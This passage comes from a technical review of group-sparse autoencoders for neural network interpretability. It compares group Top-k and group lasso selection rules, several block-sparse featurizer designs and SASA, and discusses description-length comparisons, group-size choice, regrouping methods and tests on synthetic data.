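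They also worked out when one pass through such an encoder finds the right groups. Suppose the dictionary is exact, its groups are orthonormal, and no two subspaces overlap by more than μ. At most γ groups are active, with norms between B_min and B_max. An inactive group's score comes only from overlap with the active groups, so it is at most γ · B_max · μ. Overlap can also lower an active group's score, but not below B_min − γ · B_max · μ. Any threshold between these two values selects the right groups. In their simulations, three groups were active with norms between 4 and 5, and the threshold was 2, which is certain to work if the overlap is below 0.13. A comparable analysis of an ordinary sparse autoencoder needs limits on every coefficient. Here only the group's norm has to be large enough, so a coordinate inside an active group can be close to zero.

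They compared their model's codes with those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder on images of handwritten digits. K-means, a standard clustering method, sorted the images by digit with 74.5% accuracy using the group-sparse codes and 54.1% using the ordinary codes, which did no better than the raw pixels. The model had ten groups, one for each digit, so part of its advantage may have come from being given the number of classes in advance.

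The 2017 model by Ma and colleagues used a different kind of penalty. They set a target η for how active a group should be on average, measured its actual average η̂ over the training examples, and penalised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another:

η log(η/η̂) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − η̂))

The penalty is zero when a group's average activation equals the target and grows with the distance between them. A second term applies the same form of penalty to each hidden unit. Because the penalty depends only on averages, it doesn't guarantee that few groups are active on any one input. With a target of 0.05, a group has no penalty whether its activation is 1 on 5% of the examples and 0 on the rest, or 0.05 on all of them. The formula also averages the sizes of the individual units' activations instead of taking a Euclidean norm over the group, so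 its value depends on the choice of axes.

More recent penalties adapt the group idea to other purposes. For example, in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models through Geometric Regularization*, Li and Ren use a penalty that gives each successive group less weight in order to find hierarchies of concepts.

### Group Top-k

Group Top-k keeps the limit on the number of active groups and drops the penalty. For each activation, the autoencoder does the following:

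1. It computes the encoder scores for all latents and cuts them into groups.
2. It takes the Euclidean norm of the scores in each group.
3. It keeps the k groups with the largest norms, with all their coefficients unchanged, and sets the others to zero.
4. It multiplies the remaining coefficients by their decoder directions and adds up the results.

An invented example with four groups of two latents shows how this differs from soft-thresholding, and from an ordinary Top-k rule that allows four latents and no negative values:

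| Group | Encoder scores | Norm | Group Top-k, k = 2 | Group soft-threshold, θ = 1 | Ordinary Top-k, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | (3, 4) | (2.4, 3.2) | (3, 4) |
| B | (−1.8, 2.4) | 3 | (−1.8, 2.4) | (−1.2, 1.6) | (0, 2.4) |
| C | (2, −1.5) | 2.5 | (0, 0) | (1.2, −0.9) | (2, 0) |
| D | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Group Top-k and the ordinary rule both leave four nonzero coefficients, but the ordinary rule spreads them over three groups. Two of those groups keep only one coefficient each, which loses the position within them. The soft-threshold keeps three groups because three have norms above 1. On another input, it might keep none or all four.

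Group Top-k fixes the number of active groups in advance and keeps strong groups at full size. But every input gets exactly k groups, whether it contains two features or fifty. Small changes can also have large effects. If group C's norm rose from 2.5 to just above 3, C would replace B entirely. Under the soft-threshold, a group near the cut-off is already close to zero, so crossing the cut-off changes little.

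Choosing by norm can also go wrong when subspaces overlap. Suppose an activation contains one feature at strength 1 and another, at right angles to it, at strength 0.5. Each has its own group, but the dictionary also contains a near-copy of the first group with an overlap of 0.9. If the encoder projects the activation onto each subspace, the norms are 1 for the first group, 0.9 for its near-copy and 0.5 for the second feature's group. With k = 2, the rule keeps the first group and its near-copy and misses the second feature. A greedy method would take the first group and subtract its contribution, leaving nothing along the near-copy, and then take the second feature's group. An encoder with its own weights can learn to lower the near-copy's score, because doing so reduces the reconstruction error it is trained on.

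A group that is never among the k largest contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. To address this, Fel and colleagues adapt an auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues used for ordinary SAEs. The adapted loss, weighted by 1/k, trains the k largest unselected groups to reconstruct what the selected groups missed. Dalili and Mahdavi apply their auxiliary loss only to latents that have been inactive for 100 training steps on GPT-2 or 1,000 on Mistral-7B. It picks these latents individually, 384 at a time for GPT-2 and 256 for Mistral-7B, even though the main selection rule works on whole groups.

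### Why the rules use the Euclidean norm

Rotating a group's axes leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so it should also leave a penalty on the feature itself unchanged. The L1 penalty, however, changes with the rotation. The coefficients (3, 4) have an L1 penalty of 7. Rotating the axes so that the point lies on one of them gives (5, 0) and a penalty of 5, while rotating them so that the point lies on the diagonal gives (3.54, 3.54) and a penalty of 7.07. An L1 penalty inside the group would therefore favour axes that pass through the most common values of the feature.

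Rotations can take a point to any other point at the same distance from the origin. A penalty that is the same under all rotations must therefore be equal at all of these points, so it can depend only on the distance, which is the Euclidean norm. This doesn't determine which function of the norm to use. The L2,0 count, the group lasso and the sum of squared norms all qualify. The sum of squared norms equals the sum of all squared coefficients, however they are grouped, and doesn't make any group exactly zero.

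The argument assumes that the directions in a group are orthonormal. If they aren't, the norm of the coefficients can differ from the length of the vector the group adds to the reconstruction. Suppose two directions have length 1 and a dot product of 0.9. The coefficients (3, 3) and (3, −3) both have norm 4.24, but the first pair adds a vector of length 5.85 and the second adds one of length 1.34. A rule that ranks groups by the norm of their coefficients would rank the two equally.

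### What a ReLU does to a group

A ReLU makes every coefficient zero or positive, so a group with two orthogonal directions can represent only a cone covering a quarter of the plane, and a group with three can represent only an eighth of the space. Neighbouring days on the ring of weekdays are 51° apart, so a 90° cone can hold at most two of the seven. The rest of the ring would be split among other groups, which groups are meant to prevent.

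Adding a third direction to the group solves this only partly. Three directions 120° apart reach the whole ring, but a point on one direction has coefficients (1, 0, 0) and norm 1, while a point halfway between two has coefficients (1, 1, 0) and norm 1.41. The group would appear stronger on some days than on others, and norm-based selection would favour those days. Allowing negative coefficients avoids both problems. The group-sparse models of Fel and colleagues, Dalili and Mahdavi, and Theodosis and colleagues all allow them.

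In TechTalks' *Why Goodfire’s block-sparse featurizers are a breakthrough in AI interpretability* (2026), Byun says that the Goodfire team got the method to work by dropping "unnecessary architecture assumptions, such as the positivity constraint on activations", and by finding a good procedure for choosing which groups to use. The geometry supports the first point, but the published experiments don't isolate the effect of dropping the constraint. When Fel and colleagues compare their groups with a Top-k SAE, the SAE is their own model with a group size of one, so it has no ReLU either, and any advantage over it must come from the grouping.

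One experiment does remove a rectifier, from SMixAE, a group-based model that Francel introduced in 2026. On artificial data, the share of each known feature that a single group recovered rose from about 0.71 to 0.85. But the experiment also replaced the selection rule, which originally chose groups across a whole batch of inputs. And SMixAE's rectifier was a leaky ReLU, which reduces negative values instead of removing them, followed by another linear map that can produce coefficients of either sign. Its groups were therefore not limited to cones even before the change, so the experiment can't measure how much damage a true cone would do.

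### Four designs side by side

Fel and colleagues built three block-sparse featurizers to test the principle in different forms. With SASA, there are four recent designs to compare. Here E_g holds the encoder weights for group g, c_g is an offset and γ is a single number that all groups share:

| | Vanilla BSF | Grassmannian BSF | Group Lasso BSF | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for group g | E_g x + c_g | γ D_gᵀ x | E_g x + c_g | E_g x |
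| Encoder and decoder weights | separate | tied | separate | separate |
| Selection | k largest norms | k largest norms | soft-threshold, one learned θ per group | k largest norms |
| Limit on the decoder | sum of squared entries of each D_g at most 1 | orthonormal directions within each group | none specified | every direction of length 1 |
| Penalty | none | none | λ times the sum of group norms | nuclear norm of each D_g E_g |

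All four have a linear decoder and train mainly on reconstruction error. SASA's nuclear-norm term influences how many dimensions a group uses.

The Vanilla BSF is closest to an ordinary Top-k SAE. Because its encoder and decoder are separate, training could double a group's coefficients and halve the length of its decoder directions without changing the reconstruction. The group would then rank higher even though its contribution was the same. The limit on the size of D_g is meant to prevent this. Fel and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transposed decoder, scaled so that the group norms are roughly the right size. They report that this prevents most groups from becoming permanently inactive, even without the auxiliary loss.

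The Grassmannian BSF is named after the Grassmannian, the set of all subspaces of a given dimension. Its scores are the projection of the activation onto the group's subspace, multiplied by γ. Their norm is therefore proportional to how much of the activation lies in that subspace, and the mismatch between coefficients and contributions cannot arise. Gradient steps gradually move the directions away from right angles, so the training code has to correct them. Fel and colleagues found that a correction every 20 steps was enough. Tying the weights reduces the strength of the reconstruction, so they learn γ during training to compensate. Because γ is a single number, it can't correct for particular overlaps, so this design is the least able to lower the score of a near-copy.

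In the Group Lasso BSF, the threshold produces exact zeros, and the penalty encourages groups to stay small or inactive during training. Tuning λ alone gave poor control over how many groups were active, so Fel and colleagues apply the penalty only while the number is above a target, which they regard as a practical device rather than a principled solution. The design also tends to leave much of a group unused. With 16 latents per group, it used about 17% of each group's dimensions, compared with roughly two-thirds for the other two designs. The soft-threshold never changes a group's direction, so it cannot cause this on any single input. The effect must develop over training, and Fel and colleagues attribute it to the shrinkage.

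SASA's gate is the same group Top-k rule with a separate encoder. On GPT-2, it keeps 20 groups of six latents for each token, which gives 120 nonzero coefficients, as many as in the SAEs that Dalili and Mahdavi compare it with. On Mistral-7B, the groups have eight latents, and training selects the strongest groups across a batch of tokens, with an average of ten per token, so tokens with more content can have more active groups. After training there may be no batch to compare with, so SASA keeps every group whose norm exceeds a fixed threshold. Dalili and Mahdavi set this threshold on the Pile, the text dataset they also trained on, so the average number of active groups may not be ten on other text.

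SASA's decoder directions have length 1 but need not be at right angles, so its coefficient norms measure strength less reliably than the Grassmannian BSF's. The coefficients also can't be rotated freely, because rotating two directions that aren't at right angles changes their lengths, which must stay at 1. The Vanilla BSF doesn't have this second problem, since a rotation leaves the sum of squared entries unchanged.

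### What the training runs compare

Fel and colleagues trained their three designs on activations from the last layer of DINOv3, a vision model, using the same training schedule for each. They varied the number of groups from 4,096 to 32,768, the group size from 1 to 32 latents, and the number of active groups from 8 to 64. After dropping the largest combinations, they had 96 models of each design, or 288 in all. For the Group Lasso BSF, they matched the average number of active groups because the number varies from input to input.

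Reconstruction improved in all three designs with more groups, larger groups and more active groups. Larger groups improved most on single directions when there were few groups in total. These comparisons favour larger groups, because 32 active groups of four latents have 128 coefficients to describe an activation, while 32 single latents have only 32. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction therefore can't rank the models, and they use a measure that also counts the information needed to store the code.

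Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that each feature has one group. If two groups both span the plane of the weekday ring, the model can use one for half of the days and the other for the rest. Only one of them is active on any token, so the L2,0 count is the same as for a single group. The group lasso penalty is also the same if each group's directions are orthonormal, and Group Top-k doesn't distinguish the two cases either. A limited number of groups somewhat discourages such duplication, but of the penalties in these four designs, only SASA's nuclear-norm term penalizes it directly.

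## How groups get their size and their members

In the recent group-sparse designs, the researcher fixes the groups before training. For example, latents 1 to 3 might form one group and latents 4 to 6 the next. Training then determines which directions share a group. The chosen group size may not suit the features, and latents that belong together may start out in different groups.

### Why reconstruction cannot choose the size

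In Fel and colleagues' training runs, larger groups had the advantage of more coefficients. When Dalili and Mahdavi kept the number of coefficients fixed on GPT-2, smaller groups did better. With 120 nonzero coefficients per token, a model can have 60 active groups of two latents or 15 active groups of eight, so smaller groups can spread the same coefficients over more features. Dalili and Mahdavi measured how well GPT-2 predicted text when it ran on the reconstructions, with 100% meaning as well as with the original activations. The score was 99.0% with groups of two and 98.4% with groups of eight.

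The absorption results for group size are also mixed. With 30 coefficients per token, going from groups of two to groups of six raised the absorption of first-letter features from 7.7% to 14.9%, but lowered absorption from 19.3% to 7.9% for families of words such as weekdays and countries.

### Counting the bits

Fel and colleagues therefore compare group sizes by minimum description length. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the autoencoder's decoder. To communicate the activations, the sender transmits the code and the reconstruction error. The best autoencoder needs the fewest bits in total.

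*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) had already applied this idea to ordinary SAEs. Sending all 768 entries of a GPT-2 activation at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits, while sending one SAE's code takes 1,405. Making the code as sparse as possible doesn't minimize its length. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would need only one active latent, but identifying that latent would take about 2,000 bits.

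For a model with G groups, of which k are active, Fel and colleagues add up four terms:

L = log₂ C(G, k) + L(z) + L(r) + L(D)/N

- The support term is the number of bits needed to say which groups are active. C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k groups from G.
- The code term L(z) covers the coefficients inside the active groups.
- The residual term L(r) covers the part of the activation that the reconstruction missed.
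- The dictionary term covers the decoder itself, which the sender transmits once and shares out over N tokens.

Grouping makes the support term much smaller. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 groups are active takes about 78 bits. If each group has three latents, an ordinary SAE of the same size has 3,000 latents, and specifying which 30 are active takes about 239 bits. Grouping needs fewer bits because selecting a group activates all three of its latents, so they don't have to be specified separately.

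The code and residual terms depend on δ, the error the receiver can accept. A coordinate with variance σ² takes ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits, or none if its variance is below δ. For example, a coordinate whose variance is 16 times δ takes 2 bits. Fel and colleagues use a smoothed version of this formula, which gives nearly the same result for large variances. For the code term, they multiply each group's total by how often the group is active. The formula treats the data as Gaussian, so it gives a ring as many bits as a filled disc with the same variances, although an ideal code for the ring would be shorter.

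To choose δ, they degraded DINOv3 activations step by step and tested how well linear classifiers still worked on them. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely fell until the activations had lost about 20% of their variance. Depth estimation was more sensitive, keeping 95% of its accuracy only up to a loss of about 10%. The main results use the 20% level.

Larger groups leave a smaller residual but require more coefficients to be encoded and a larger dictionary. The number of bits per token that the dictionary adds depends heavily on how many tokens it is used for. By Fel and colleagues' formula, a dictionary of 32,768 groups of three latents adds about 10 bits per token over 100 million tokens, and about 87 over 10 million.

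For the Grassmannian BSF, the total was lowest at group sizes of 2 to 4, and the best size fell slightly as the number of groups grew. The Vanilla BSF did best at sizes of 1 to 3, depending on the setting, and at size 1 it is an ordinary SAE. The Group Lasso BSF tolerated the largest groups but left a larger residual. Fel and colleagues caution that the minima are shallow and the grid of sizes is coarse, and they rely only on the general finding that moderately sized groups give shorter descriptions. Their limit on total latents also ruled out sizes above 4 when there were 32,768 groups, so they could not have found a larger optimum there.

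We can learn less about the support term from these results than the example above suggests. Each curve keeps the number of groups and the number of active groups fixed while the group size varies, so the support term is constant along it. The single-latent model at the start of a curve has as many latents as the others have groups, and far fewer coefficients. A closer match for 4,096 groups of four with 8 active would be 16,384 single latents with 32 active. The support term is then about 81 bits for the groups and 330 for the single latents, but the single latents can combine more freely and may leave a smaller residual. The sweep includes both models, though on different curves.

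### How much of a group is in use

A group can also leave some of its dimensions unused. Fel and colleagues measure this with the stable rank of a group's codes, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance along any one direction. The stable rank is 1 if the codes use only one direction and 2 if they are spread evenly around a circle. On DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off near 3, even when each group had 16 latents. They conclude that DINOv3's features are roughly three-dimensional on average.

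The stable rank, however, gives little weight to weak directions. Suppose a group of 16 has variance 1 along one direction and 0.133 along each of the other fifteen. Its stable rank is 3, although it uses all sixteen. Its effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the variances, is about 11.5. Fel and colleagues' figure of two-thirds for the Vanilla and Grassmannian BSFs is an effective rank, so groups of 16 used about ten dimensions. The average group therefore had a few strong directions and many weaker ones. The weaker ones could belong to the feature or come from other features or noise, and neither measure distinguishes these possibilities.

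Jerpelea and Ananthram tried many configurations on DINOv3 and CLIP and also settled on groups of three.

### Shrinking dimensions during training

SASA starts with groups that may be too large and tries to reduce them during training. Its loss includes the term

λ(‖D₁E₁‖_* + … + ‖D_G E_G‖_*)

The matrix D_g E_g maps an activation to group g's contribution. Its singular values measure how strongly the group passes on each of its main directions, and the nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is their sum. The number of nonzero singular values is the number of dimensions the group uses. Penalising their sum tends to make some of them zero, much as the L1 penalty tends to make some latents zero.

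If a group reconstructs one feature and keeps a fraction s of it along a direction in which the feature has variance v, the loss along that direction is v(1 − s)² + λs. This is smallest at s = 1 − λ/(2v), or at s = 0 if that value is negative. With λ = 0.1, the group keeps 95% of the feature along a direction with variance 1 and none of it along a direction with variance 0.04.

The same term raises the loss when two groups split one feature, because each group needs its own set of singular values. For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, again with λ = 0.1, a single group has a loss of 0.19. If two groups each take a pair of opposite quarters of the circle, the loss is about 0.33. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version for a feature spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in d dimensions. If only one group may be active and λ is between 0 and t²/d, every solution with the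 lowest loss uses a single group that spans the feature's subspace. The proof covers only one feature and does not guarantee that training finds such a solution.

They tested the effect on group size with artificial activations. Each activation was a sum of eight features out of 128, and the features had between one and eight dimensions. SASA had 128 groups of ten latents. This test measured a group's dimensions as the number of singular values needed to reach 90% of the sum of their squares:

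| | Dimensions used for a 1-dimensional feature | Dimensions used for an 8-dimensional feature | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 7.1 | 8.1 | 98.3% |
| With the penalty | 4.2 | 7.9 | 97.2% |

The penalty shrank the groups that had more dimensions than they needed and left the others almost unchanged. But a group matched to a one-dimensional feature still used about four dimensions, so a group's size is a poor guide to how many dimensions its feature has. In this test λ was 300, whereas in the main GPT-2 comparison it was 0.5. The two datasets may differ in scale, so the result doesn't show how strongly the penalty affects groups in GPT-2.

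### Groups of different sizes

Jerpelea and Ananthram tested whether training would match features to groups of the right size if an autoencoder had groups of several sizes. They used artificial data with 64 straight-line features and 64 curved ones, and replaced their 256 groups of three latents with 128 single latents, 38 groups of two and 90 groups of three. None of their four selection rules matched the features to groups of the right size.

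The ordinary group Top-k rule favoured the groups of three because they tend to have larger norms. A subspace with more dimensions captures more of any activation, including noise and unrelated features. Most of the straight-line features ended up in these groups, and the model no longer recovered the curved features.

They then divided each group's norm by the square root of its size, and single latents were selected too often. This division corrects for noise, because a random vector's expected squared length within a subspace grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, but it understates the strength of a real feature in a larger group. A ring of radius 1 gives its group a norm of 1 whether the group has two latents or three, but dividing by √3 lowers the three-latent group's score to 0.58. A straight-line feature of the same strength in a single latent keeps its score of 1.

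Subtracting a penalty proportional to group size failed in a similar way. Replacing Top-k with JumpReLU, which gives each unit a threshold, plus a penalty on the number of active units did no better.

Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that the mixed sizes would give a lower loss than equal sizes if every feature were in a suitable group. Training didn't reach that arrangement, because features attach to groups in the first few passes through the data. Gradient descent doesn't move them later, because the loss would have to rise for a long stretch before it fell.

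### Unrelated features in one group

With equal groups of three, Jerpelea and Ananthram sometimes found up to three separate one-dimensional features in a single group. The group penalty does not discourage this. If the three features are at right angles to each other, a group can give each its own axis and reconstruct all of them exactly. When two of them occur together, one active group covers both, which leaves room for another group to be active. Merging can therefore lower the loss, especially for features that often occur together.

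When a group merges several features, its norm shows only that at least one of them is present. A plot of the group's coordinates can reveal the merger if the features rarely occur together, because the points then lie along separate lines. If the features often occur together, the points fill the space between the lines, and the group looks more like one multi-dimensional feature.

The problem of unrelated features sharing a group is worse in a crosscoder, an autoencoder that uses one shared code for two models and has a separate decoder for each. Jerpelea and Ananthram built a crosscoder with groups and tested it on artificial data in which the two models shared 64 features and each had 32 of its own. It often put a feature of the first model and an unrelated feature of the second in the same group. A single latent could hardly combine the two, because both decoders would multiply their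 directions by the same number. A group has several coordinates, so one decoder can use the first and the other decoder can use the rest. To reduce these mergers, they reserved some groups for each model and set the other model's decoder to zero for those groups.

### What happens when the starting groups are wrong

Even if the groups have the right size, training still has to bring the right directions together in each of them. A small team of interpretability researchers studied this in 2024 and published its mostly negative results in 2025. They built artificial data from 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions. Two random unit vectors defined each circle, which made most of them slightly elliptical. Each activation included a random point from each circle with probability 1/100, so an activation was the sum of 16 points on average.

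They first trained ordinary SAEs with 12,800 and 25,600 latents. The SAEs found the planes of the circles and activated about as many latents as the team considered ideal, but explained only about half the variance. The larger SAE had roughly twice as many directions per plane as the smaller one.

The team then put the latents in pairs and replaced the L1 penalty with a group lasso penalty. Both directions in a pair ended up in the plane of the same circle, but they were copies of each other because copying lowers the penalty. One latent with value 1 has a group norm of 1, whereas two identical latents, each with value 0.5, together add the same vector to the reconstruction and have a group norm of only 0.71. Adding a loss term that penalised positive dot products within a pair made the directions perpendicular. Designs that count active groups don't reward copying in this way, and the Grassmannian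 BSF prevents it by requiring perpendicular directions.

The pairs still covered each circle several times over, and the team never really solved this. They describe the model as an ordinary SAE with a different penalty, so its latents presumably could not be negative. A pair could then cover only part of a circle, so some division was probably unavoidable. Later group-sparse models allow negative values but still sometimes split a feature over two groups. When the team trained paired latents on GPT-2, the planes of weekdays and months also took many latents to span.

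In another test, the team took a model trained on artificial data, shuffled its latents so that the pairs no longer matched, and resumed training. The model could not regroup them correctly. Putting two related latents in the same group would lower the loss, but nothing in training moves them toward the same group while they are in separate ones. The earlier runs had probably succeeded because the data was simple enough for the right directions to form together from the start. The team was less confident that this would happen with real text.

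A small calculation shows how wrong groups can persist. Suppose two circles of radius 1 lie in perpendicular planes, and each has two perpendicular directions whose coefficients can take either sign. If each group contains one direction from each circle, a point on either circle usually activates both groups, and the sum of the group norms averages 1.27 around the circle, compared with 1 for the correct groups.

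To correct the groups, training has to exchange two directions. It could rotate both through 90° at the same rate, which keeps them perpendicular and the reconstruction exact. But the average group lasso penalty rises to about 1.32 roughly a third of the way through the turn before it falls to 1, so gradient descent would have to increase the penalty before reducing it. A penalty that counts active groups stays constant until the exchange is complete, so it provides no gradient to start the exchange.

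### Reassigning latents that fire together

The simplest remedy the team proposed was to regroup the latents periodically during training by how often they fire together, measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of inputs on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They never tried this, but earlier work on sparse coding had done something similar.

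The algorithm in *Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations* (Rosenblum, Zelnik-Manor and Eldar, 2010) alternates between forming groups and improving the directions inside them. Each latent starts as its own group. The algorithm then repeatedly merges the two groups that are active together on the most inputs, as long as the merged group doesn't exceed a maximum size. In the paper's example with four latents and four inputs, the number of active groups, summed over the inputs, is seven before merging. Pairing the first latent with the third and the second with the fourth reduces it to four, one per input. The algorithm next adjusts the directions in each group to fit the inputs that use it, computes new codes and forms the groups again. Because the groups are formed again each time, a latent can move from one group to another without passing through worse arrangements in between.

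They tested the method on 5,000 artificial signals in 30 dimensions. The true dictionary had 20 groups of three latents, and two groups were active in each signal. Without noise, the algorithm recovered 93% of the groups. When they kept an arbitrary initial grouping and only adjusted the directions, the algorithm consistently failed to recover the groups, much as in the shuffling test.

The method lost its clear advantage over ordinary dictionary learning when four or more groups were active, and it reconstructed the signals less accurately when noise was heavy. It can form groups of different sizes because the researcher sets only a maximum, but it recovered a smaller share on a mixture of groups of two and three than in the main test. It also keeps merging latents, even ones with no inputs in common, until no merger fits under the maximum. The rationale is that extra directions may reduce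 the error, but in interpretability work, merging this way could put unrelated features in one group. SAEs for language models also have tens of thousands of latents or more, instead of 60.

Firing together is also an imperfect sign that latents belong in the same group. *Correlation and Class Based Block Formation for Improved Structured Dictionary Learning* (2017) notes that a greedy coding method tends not to use two similar latents on the same input, so merging by shared inputs groups latents whose directions are highly uncorrelated. It proposes merging latents with similar directions instead, but this has the same problem as regrouping SAE latents by direction.

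Bhalla and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that latents may fire together because two separate concepts often occur in the same text. A latent that is active on nearly every input also overlaps with all the others, but Jaccard similarity reduces this second problem. If one latent is always active and another is active on 1% of inputs, they share every input on which the second fires, but their Jaccard similarity is only 0.01. Jaccard similarity still cannot distinguish two parts of one feature from two features that usually appear together.

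### Letting the groups form during training

Two other proposals would let groups change without a separate regrouping step. In the first, latents have a fixed order, and any unbroken run of active latents counts as a group for that input. If latents 5, 6 and 7 are active and 4 and 8 are not, the penalty uses the norm of the three together. Groups could then have any size, including one, which matters because many features may have only one dimension. One member of the team tried this, apparently without promising results. The second proposal, a softer version of the first, would weight every pair of active latents by how close they are in the order. The team doesn't report trying it.

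The other proposal gives each latent a position in a separate low-dimensional space. The closer two latents are, the more strongly they count as one group. Training would adjust these positions along with the autoencoder's other parameters. It would also need a force that pushes latents apart, since otherwise they could all collapse into one group. Calculating that force for many latents takes a lot of compute. Finding close neighbours would take less compute if the latents were arranged along a line, but they would then have difficulty moving past one another.

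The team tested only the positions, using a table of points in a plane and no autoencoder. Training pulled items that occurred together to within a distance of 0.1 and pushed the others at least 1 apart. When only one pair occurred at a time, the method found the pairs. In a harder version, each pair occurred independently with probability 0.1, so several could appear at once. The correct partners still ended up together, but occasional attraction between unrelated pairs bent the arrangement into a ring. This version was still easier than real text, where related concepts occur together much more often than by chance.

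## Tests on data whose structure is known

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so researchers who train a group-sparse autoencoder on its activations can't check the learned groups against the true features. With artificial data, they choose the features, add them together to make activations, and then compare each learned group with the feature it should match. A few mathematical results also give conditions under which the groups should match the features, though each covers a simpler case than the models in use.

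### What the theory guarantees

Theodosis and colleagues proved the result that comes closest to actual training. They assume that a true dictionary of groups generated the data and that their autoencoder, described earlier, learns from it by gradient descent. For each group, they compare the matrix of learned directions, A_g, with the true one. Each training step changes the squared distance between the two as follows:

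new distance² ≤ (1 − ρ) · old distance² + c

The proof shows that the gradient, averaged over unlimited data, points roughly along the difference between the learned and true directions, so a step against it reduces that difference. The squared distance shrinks until it is about c/ρ, so training brings the learned directions near the true ones without reaching them exactly. The rate ρ grows with the learning rate and with how often the group is active, and c comes mainly from interference between groups.

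The theorem has four main conditions:

- Only a few groups are active at once (at most about log n, for activations with n entries), and their norms lie between fixed limits.
- Chance decides which groups are active, and the coefficients of different groups are uncorrelated.
- The directions within each group are orthonormal, and different groups overlap little.
- Training starts near the answer, with every learned group within a distance δ of its true group.

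The last condition is the most restrictive. For the norms and threshold that Theodosis and colleagues used in their simulations, the proof guarantees that the model selects the right groups only if δ is at most about 0.105, even when the groups don't overlap. Yet the simulations started from directions whose correlation with the true ones averaged only 0.15, which is a distance of about 1.8 for a group of two unit directions. The learned dictionary still moved towards the true one, so convergence is possible from much further away than the theorem covers.

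The simulation nevertheless started from a noisy copy of the true dictionary, so each learned group began close to a true one. In the earlier shuffling test, the directions were correct but grouped with the wrong ones, and training could not correct the grouping. Starting close to the true groups avoids that problem.

The simulated data consisted of 10,000 activations with 950 entries each, made from 500 groups of two directions. Even when the noise was almost as strong as the signal, the group-sparse autoencoder learned a dictionary closer to the true one than an ordinary sparse autoencoder did. It also identified the active groups, which the ordinary one did not. But 1,000 directions in 950 dimensions hardly need to overlap, whereas a sparse autoencoder for a language model may have 32 directions per dimension.

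Other results assume that the dictionary is known and concern only whether the active groups can be identified. Dalili and Mahdavi cite a theorem that guarantees this when there are fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) active groups, a condition that is hard to meet at the size of real models. Their GPT-2 model has 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, so some pair of directions must overlap by at least 0.036. If all the groups are orthonormal, the condition then covers at most 14 active groups, but the model uses 20. Selection may still succeed with 20 groups, but this theorem can't guarantee it.

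### Whether two training runs agree

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask whether repeated training gives the same result. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent runs on unlimited data produce almost the same dictionary and the same codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. They prove that this holds under four conditions:

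- The reconstruction error is low.
- For each combination of active latents, the coefficients take a wide enough range of values.
- Latents that are active on the same input, or on either of two inputs, have directions that are close to perpendicular.
- Latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

To state the third condition exactly, take any two inputs and any code z that uses only latents active on at least one of them. The length of the reconstruction must then be close to the length of the code:

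(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

With the other conditions fixed, the differences between runs go to zero as the reconstruction error does. Nelson and colleagues also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents on the same inputs, so a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee that the same latents activate in every run.

This result covers only single directions, while the convergence theorem and the overlap condition cover groups. The fourth condition requires that, for any latent, two inputs can share that latent and no others. In a group-sparse autoencoder, two inputs that share one latent of a group share the whole group, so the condition fails by design. To cover groups, the result would have to treat each group as one unit and allow its axes to rotate between runs.

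The synthetic experiments of Nelson and colleagues used 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. Two ordinary Top-k SAEs agreed poorly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 between matched directions and an 11% overlap between active latents. Allowing negative coefficients raised these figures to 0.94 and 49%, a change that suited the data because the artificial coefficients were as often negative as positive. Adding an encoder that refines its code in five steps and a penalty that keeps directions closer to perpendicular raised them to 0.999 and 99.7%. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the encoder rather than the dictionary. The group-sparse models in use also choose their groups in a single pass.

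### One shape at a time

In the simplest test of a group-sparse model, each input contains only one feature. Dalili and Mahdavi placed a circle, a sphere and a helix in a 64-dimensional space, added 5% noise, and compared SASA with ordinary SAEs. Every dictionary had 256 decoder directions. SASA activated one group of four latents per input, and the Top-k and BatchTopK SAEs activated four latents.

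One SASA group responded across the whole of each shape, using two dimensions for the circle and three each for the sphere and the helix. The ordinary SAEs used different latents for different regions of each shape, even though four active latents are enough to span any of the three.

Dalili and Mahdavi display the division by colouring each point by the decoder direction most closely aligned with it. This exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because even two perpendicular directions that reconstruct a circle perfectly would divide it into differently coloured arcs. Many colours are therefore better evidence of splitting than separate patches are. The test also provides little evidence about separating features that occur together, which is the harder part of the problem.

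### Four features at once

Fel and colleagues tested their BSFs on sums of features. They created 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and the rest were circles, flat disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. Each feature lay in a randomly oriented subspace of one to three dimensions, and all had the same average size. Each activation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen features, with no noise added. The researchers trained the models on 300,000 activations and scored them on another 100,000.

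Their score is the recovery R². For each feature, they find the group whose activity best predicts whether the feature is present. They then take the inputs that contain the feature and use this group alone to reconstruct the feature's contribution:

R² = 1 − (squared error) / (variance of the true contribution)

A group that reproduces the feature exactly scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the feature's average position scores 0. A group that captures only two of a sphere's three axes scores 0.67, because each axis carries a third of the variance. The score can therefore reveal a partly captured feature even when other groups supply the rest and the total reconstruction is good.

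| Model | Recovery R² | Recovery R² after changes by Fel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Three BSFs | 0.93 to 0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Top-k SAE | 0.53 | – |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Oracle | 0.99 | – |

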